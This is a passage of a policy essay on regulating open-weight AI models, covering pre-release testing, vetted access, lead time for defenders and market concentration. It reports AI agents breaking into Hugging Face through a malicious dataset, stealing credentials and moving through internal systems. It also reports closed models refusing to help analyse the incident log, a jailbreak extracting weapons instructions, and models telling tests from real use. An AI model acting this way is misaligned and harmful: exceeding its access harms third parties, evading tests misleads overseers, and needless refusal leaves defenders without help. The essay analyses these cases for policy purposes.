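Webster observes that Beijing could already stop a release by legal or other means, so it evidently did not consider GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, since the government already watches the platforms they would need to reach people, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, the Commerce Ministry gave a similar reason for the draft, warning that hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure and core government systems.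 If the ministry means it, China has its own reason to hold back a dangerous model, whatever the United States does.

### Testing before release

The most direct proposal is to test every sufficiently capable model before release and refuse permission to those that fail. MacCarthy's plan would do this for both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues would have government AI institutes define the danger levels and testing methods. A developer would then submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the model meets the standard.

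The effect of a test depends largely on what counts as failing. If the testers refuse only models with a high marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of models already available, one careless release permanently lowers the standard for everybody. If they judge absolute risk instead, they will sometimes refuse a model when an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. The developer will find this absurd, and its customers may just use the other model.

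Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a test specifically for open weights that checks whether a model's safeguards survive an attacker's fine-tuning. This is the right thing to measure, but no current safeguard would reliably pass. In practice, the developer would have to show that the model is safe with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. A weak model can easily pass that test, but a very capable one might never pass, in which case the test would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models.

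### Letting some people in first

Vetted access would give some people a model's weights without publishing them to everyone. Özcan and colleagues suggest that most models could stay open, while qualified researchers could download the riskier ones through a programme like UK Biobank, which shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with the riskier models in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

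Toh and Jain would give the job of sorting models to regulators or safety institutes and not to developers. Their scheme has three tiers:

1. models for learning, which anyone may download
2. models for research and development, with registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises
3. frontier models, which vetted organisations may use but nobody may download

Regulators would score each model on its capability, its autonomy, the kind of work it is for and its safety record. The model's overall tier would be the highest it received on any of these. A developer could not get an autonomous hacking agent into the first tier by calling it a teaching aid. This rule is cautious, but a single badly designed test could make a harmless model unavailable.

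Downloads for vetted researchers have the weakness that Meta discovered with LLaMA. If 200 laboratories each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.*

A leak from a medical database harms the patients in it, but a leak of weights would make the model permanently available to everyone. Sandboxes are much safer for that reason, although they don't suit every kind of research.

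American export rules might also discourage developers from taking the precaution of letting only approved researchers download their weights. Weights released this way are not "published", so a foreign researcher might need a licence if the government controlled the model's export. A developer could avoid that paperwork by giving the weights to everybody.

### Trading protection for open releases

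The Manhattan Institute wants American developers to release more open-weight models, on a predictable schedule. The leading American developers have asked Congress for a *safe harbour* from antitrust law, the rules against collusion between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes that Congress grant it only to developers that promise to publish capable open-weight models regularly, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

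Only companies that want the protection would have to comply. If a model failed its evaluation, the developer would keep the weights private, at least for now. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of limited use to the developer's rivals. The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best closed models, so to compete, an American developer would have to publish something close to its own best model from six months earlier.

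This could be a reasonable trade if equally capable Chinese models were already public, because the American ones would then add little risk. The schedule is more worrying, because a company that must release a model by June or lose its legal protection will press the evaluators to approve one. The case for the plan would also change if Beijing began refusing licences. American developers would then have to keep supplying open models that were no longer available from anyone else, and their releases would determine the length of the open-closed lag.

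### When one country stays out

Testing and vetted access share a difficulty, which is that a single country outside the rules can supply everyone. The benefit of a refusal, measured in time, is

*time gained = date of the first open release with the rule − date of the first open release without it.*

If an American company is ready to publish a model with a dangerous ability in March and a Chinese company will publish an equivalent in July, an American refusal gains four months. It gains nothing if the Chinese model comes out first, which is more typical at present because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. American testers can usually examine these models only after release. CAISI's judgement of GLM-5.2 came in July, when the weights had been public since mid-June. Such a test can still warn hospitals and software companies about what is coming, but it is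 too late to affect the release.

Critics argue that regulation by one country alone would also do harm. A Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case against domestic rules that penalise open weights. A Lawfare article rejects as a fallacy the broader argument that the United States should not regulate AI because China will not.

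The critics are right about a complete ban, which would sacrifice the benefits of American open models and cause very little delay. Their arguments about testing are much less convincing. Most open-weight models would presumably pass, so American companies would keep publishing them, and the few that failed would be the ones most likely to cause serious harm. Blocking the release of a model that fails gains time whenever its American developer is ahead, which may well be the case if the developer has been keeping a stronger model private. A country that tests its own developers' models will also at least have a standard to offer when it asks others to join.

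The Montreal Protocol's members could pressure countries that stayed out by refusing to trade in CFCs with them. A boycott of published weights would be much weaker, because the developer gives them away and loses no sale when a government forbids the download. Governments would have to restrict something the developer sells, such as its hosted service, or something it needs to buy, such as chips. The United States already restricts China's supply of chips for other reasons. It could offer to relax some of those restrictions in return for Chinese limits on publishing weights, but that would also help Chinese companies train their next models.

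## Whether it still matters that few companies lead

None of these laws or proposals would take back the models people have already downloaded, which raises the question of how much the leading companies' position still matters. Some think it stops mattering once capable weights have spread. Others think it matters a great deal, either because a few companies decide what gets published or because their lead gives everyone else time to prepare. Still others see the concentration itself as the danger and open weights as a remedy. Several of these views are compatible.

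### The case that it stops mattering

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for a government. A *frontier target* is the set of most capable models at the time. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid.

Any given AI ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, so a government that wants to keep it from people who would misuse it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

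Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* applies similar reasoning to competition between countries. American strategy has relied on controlling a few chokepoints, such as advanced chips, but Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. The article concedes that downloads do not equal products or revenue.

Toner's argument is persuasive about terrorists and criminals, but she says it doesn't apply to frontier targets. Amodei's greatest worry is about the frontier. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, he describes an authoritarian government that trains a more powerful model than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army. In that case, it would still matter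 who leads, even if every older model were free to download.

### A few companies decide what gets published

Even when the risk is misuse, somebody has to publish a model before it can spread. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Casper and colleagues add that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. So a handful of companies make irreversible release decisions by different rules. Improving the judgement of five or six companies would improve most of the releases that matter.

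Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, thinks this view puts too much weight on one decision. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, he points out that a product builder decides what data and tools a model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. A content system can let a model propose deleting an article without letting it delete one. Buytaert would put legal duties on each of these people and block a release only if the answer to both of these questions were clearly yes:

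- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, or would people get the same thing from another country?

Buytaert is right about accidents. If a company's assistant deletes its customer database, the people who gave it permission to do so are the obvious ones to blame. But his approach doesn't help much with someone who builds their own system to attack others, because that person sets the permissions. Buytaert accepts that the release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought it only a matter of time.

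His second question is also the best objection to relying on the leading companies' judgement, because a single developer that publishes its model's weights can undo the restraint of all the others.

### How much danger a release adds

Buytaert's first question is about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

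1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, covering threats from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on the internet. They stress that an incomplete analysis doesn't make a study wrong, but such a study alone can't show that open-weight models have increased the risk.

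Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats themselves. One was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find the flaws first. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models to find such flaws, so they judged the marginal risk to be low.

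The other threat was fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made these possible for years, but open-weight image models made them much easier to produce. Someone could fine-tune a model on pictures of one person and share the result with people who had no technical skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get round the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here. There were already many real victims, and there was no good technical defence. They thought it was no longer feasible to stop the general models from spreading, but that platforms could still act against the images and against models tailored to make them.

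The judgement about software has held up less well. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them. Since then, researchers have used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. This is much stronger evidence of capability than anyone had in 2024, though it doesn't prove harm, since the attacks came from researchers rather than criminals.

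Evidence about marginal risk is still scarce. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations don't systematically compare open-weight models with a baseline. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were an exception. The model slightly outperformed rival open models, which suggests that its release added little to what was already public, though all of these models could still be dangerous.

A jailbreak of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 shows how easy it is to skip the comparison with other sources. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a company that helps others defend their AI systems, spent a week getting round the model's safeguards and obtained instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin. This is good evidence that the safeguards are weak, but it reveals little about marginal risk unless somebody also checks whether the instructions work and whether a novice could have found them elsewhere.

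The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing an open release with a closed release of the same model, and warn against assuming that the closed one is safe. Suppose the filters on a closed model stop 60% of harmful requests. Publishing the weights raises the share that succeed from 40% to nearly 100%, an increase of about two and a half times. If the filters stop 99%, the share rises from 1% to nearly 100%, or about a hundredfold. So as companies get better at protecting closed models, publishing an equally capable model adds more risk relative to the closed release, even though the published model is no more dangerous than before.

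Kapoor and colleagues say their six steps are not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. The steps don't weigh the risks against the benefits, and they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What a lead is worth to defenders

Toner wants governments to treat the lag between the best models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*. During that lag, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

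Let *L* be the open-closed lag for some dangerous ability, and let *D* be the time by which defenders are ready, both counted in months from the first closed model that has the ability. Then

*exposure = D − L if D is greater than L, and zero otherwise.*

Take a lag of five months, which is within the range of recent estimates for cyberattacks. If software companies need three months to repair the flaws that the new model can find, they finish two months before the open-weight version arrives, and the exposure is zero. If a medical response to a new biological threat takes 24 months, the exposure lasts

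*24 − 5 = 19 months.*

Nobody has a good estimate of the lag in biology, so the 19-month figure is only an illustration. But 24 months is hardly pessimistic, because Amodei calls defence against engineered pandemic viruses a multi-year task in the best case. He has in mind Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines.

There are two ways to shorten the exposure, and Toner supports both. Delaying the open release increases *L*, and predicting a dangerous ability before any model has it lets defenders start early, which reduces *D*.

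| Case | L (months) | D (months) | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Software repair, started four months late | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Medical response | 5 | 24 | 19 |
| Medical response, started a year early | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Medical response, open release delayed by six months | 11 | 24 | 13 |

An extra six months of lag does not help software companies that start on time, because they have already finished by then. It shortens the medical exposure by six months, while an early start shortens it by twelve, and doing both would leave only one month. This is a reason to worry more about publishing biological abilities than most others, and to start preparing before a dangerous model appears.

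In 2025 Toner thought the warning for biology had already come, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. She therefore argued that work on defences should start at once. A government that began a 24-month programme then would expect to finish it in 2027.

The formula leaves out a lot. Defenders finish at different times. If most hospitals install a software update within three months but some take a year, the slow ones are exposed for seven months while the rest are safe. The formula also measures how long exposure lasts, not the damage it could cause, and a month in which someone could start a pandemic is much worse than a month in which someone could send better scam emails.

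It also understates the risk from the closed model by treating it as harmless until the open one arrives. CBS News mentions Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", so defenders probably have less time than *L*.

### Why a lead can go to waste

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what people could do with the time. They divide the measures by where each one interrupts the harm, and use the example of a criminal who sends deceptive emails to steal a company's secrets:

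- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company could keep its employees' names and contact details private.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff, flag suspicious messages and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
- *Remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds. The company could put some false documents on its servers, so that a thief wouldn't know which ones to trust.

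This helps with the long medical delays, because *D* doesn't have to mean the time until a perfect defence exists. Stockpiling masks or asking DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers takes less time than developing a vaccine. A hospital that can't repair all its software this year may still be able to buy backup power. Such measures may not stop an attack, but they can make the remaining months less dangerous.

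The best closed models can help with some of this. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using them to find and fix security flaws faster than people with widely available models can exploit them. But that works only if the people who maintain the software can use the closed models. If a company keeps a strong model to itself, defenders get no help from it, and widely available models still catch up. The June order cut off the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. The cutoff lasted at least two weeks, nearly a tenth of a five-month lead.

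Access isn't enough either, because somebody has to act. A hospital won't replace its old computers just because a laboratory in San Francisco has published an alarming test result. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why societies often fail to act. The people who need to know about a danger may not have heard of it, the institutions that should respond may lack money or skill, and a response may need several countries to cooperate. They point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

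Bernardi and colleagues give better examples. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, put money into protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get good at finding security flaws. Bernardi and colleagues also want companies to release models in stages, so that others have time to react.

Toner admits that this might fail. If AI advances very quickly, governments could face several new threats at once, and she isn't very optimistic that they would cope. The case for using the lead is still strong, because keeping dangerous abilities away from everyone indefinitely is even less likely to work.

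### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The argument over who benefits from access became public in July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 came out. The technology companies' letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", appeared on 24 July. It started with 25 signatory firms, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

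On security, Nvidia and the letter's other signers mainly argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They also argue that outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers have long done with open-source software.

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

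He disagreed with the letter about attackers and defenders, and thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

Both sides can be right because they have different fields in mind. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for human immune systems. Defenders may well need strong models, as the letter argues, but publishing the weights gives those models to attackers too, and a developer can sometimes give defenders access without publishing the weights.

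Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question, but tests can only show what a model is able to do. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how fast hospitals will update their software and how long a vaccine will take. Tse and colleagues also warn that testing is getting harder, because the best models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

Each side has money at stake. Wider use of open-weight models would sell more of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard (2026) notes, and restrictions on them would protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that it and Anthropic have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

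### What Hugging Face's investigation shows

The signatories had an example in the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month. OpenAI's agents had used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then stolen credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Safeguards on closed models hindered this work, and Fortune (2026) later reported that those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also meant that the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

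Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that banning Chinese models could hurt American security, because a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help. That is a fair point, but the company might have managed with an American open-weight model, which nobody seems to have tested.

The case is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but people have drawn more from it than it supports. It is a single incident at a company with unusual expertise and its own AI hardware. A small business without suitable machines would have had more trouble. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, although OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using them when the two teams made contact.

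GLM-5.2 succeeded because it did not refuse to read the log, not because it was the most capable model available. Developers of closed models could prevent many such refusals by giving approved investigators a version with fewer restrictions. They would find it harder to match the privacy of a model that runs on the victim's own machines. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

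The letter says defenders need comparable capabilities, but Hugging Face managed with a weaker model than the ones that had attacked it. The case therefore supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available much more strongly than it supports publishing the most capable models as soon as they exist.

The attack also came from closed models, which counts against the view that keeping weights private is enough. The Cato Institute cites the episode in defence of open models but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

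### Whether released models become less dangerous with age

The lead-time formula assumes that exposure ends once defenders are ready, which holds only if the published model doesn't become more capable. But people can fine-tune the weights, connect them to better software and run them on cheaper hardware. Toner worries that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Tse and colleagues say that the stronger reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards, and that later fine-tuning could make the model even less safe. They want predefined events to trigger a new comparison, so that a model's assessment continues after its release.

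A rough way to think about cyberattacks is

*chance of success = share of targets still vulnerable × chance that the model can exploit them.*

Suppose half of all targets are vulnerable when a model comes out and it can exploit one in ten of those. Its chance of success against a random target is 5%. Two years later, defenders have reduced the vulnerable share to 20%, but better tools let the same model exploit four in ten. The chance is now

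*0.20 × 0.40 = 8%,*

so the old model has become more dangerous although defences have improved. If defenders had reduced the vulnerable share to 5%, the chance would have fallen to 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that improving defences isn't enough if the tools improve faster.

The answer probably differs by field. In computer security, old models should usually become less dangerous to organisations that keep their software up to date, because defenders can use newer models to find the same flaws first, though organisations that don't update may be in more danger every year. In biology, the danger could grow for a long time before vaccines and monitoring catch up. For fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing the models already released, whatever safeguards later models had.

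An old model's marginal risk can fall while its absolute risk rises. Once someone publishes a better model, removing the old one would prevent very little harm, because criminals would use the new one instead. A developer who says its old model now adds no risk may be right, but that could be because newer models have made the world more dangerous.

### Concentration as a danger in itself

Supporters of open weights also argue that a few companies shouldn't control such an important technology. Two days before the companies' letter, more than 200 start-ups warned the US government that restricting foreign models could create a monopoly among AI giants, The Indian Express reported. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the leading closed laboratories "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, according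 to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Kapoor and colleagues give two good reasons to worry. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, which matters more as people come to rely on such models for information and communication. And if thousands of products depend on one model, they can all fail together. They cite Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that created security risks for an enormous number of machines at once. The June suspension of Fable 5 was a similar failure, since every customer lost the model on the same evening.

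Open weights partly help with both problems. A business can change a published model's behaviour and keep using the model if its developer shuts down. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce concentration in the supply of chips. They also note that developers of open models generally don't see how people use their models, so they miss feedback that developers of closed models can use to improve theirs.

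Open weights can themselves create concentration. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, so a hidden weakness in Alibaba's Qwen could end up in many products whose makers consider themselves independent. Fine-tuning makes the models built on Qwen behave differently from one another, but it may leave the weakness in place.

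The wish for competition conflicts less with caution than the July argument suggested. In their own letter, the companies recommend efficient, specialised models for most work and the most capable ones only for the hardest problems. Many of the benefits of open weights therefore come from models some way behind the frontier. A hospital can summarise patient notes on its own computers with last year's model. Holding back the few models with the most dangerous abilities until defenders are ready would do the hospital very little harm.

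Buytaert worries that the rules for those few models could become too expensive for all but the largest laboratories to follow, which would protect those laboratories without necessarily making anyone safer. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would address much of the problem for now. But a start-up's model in 2028 may be as capable as a leading laboratory's is today, so a fixed threshold would gradually bring smaller developers under the rules.
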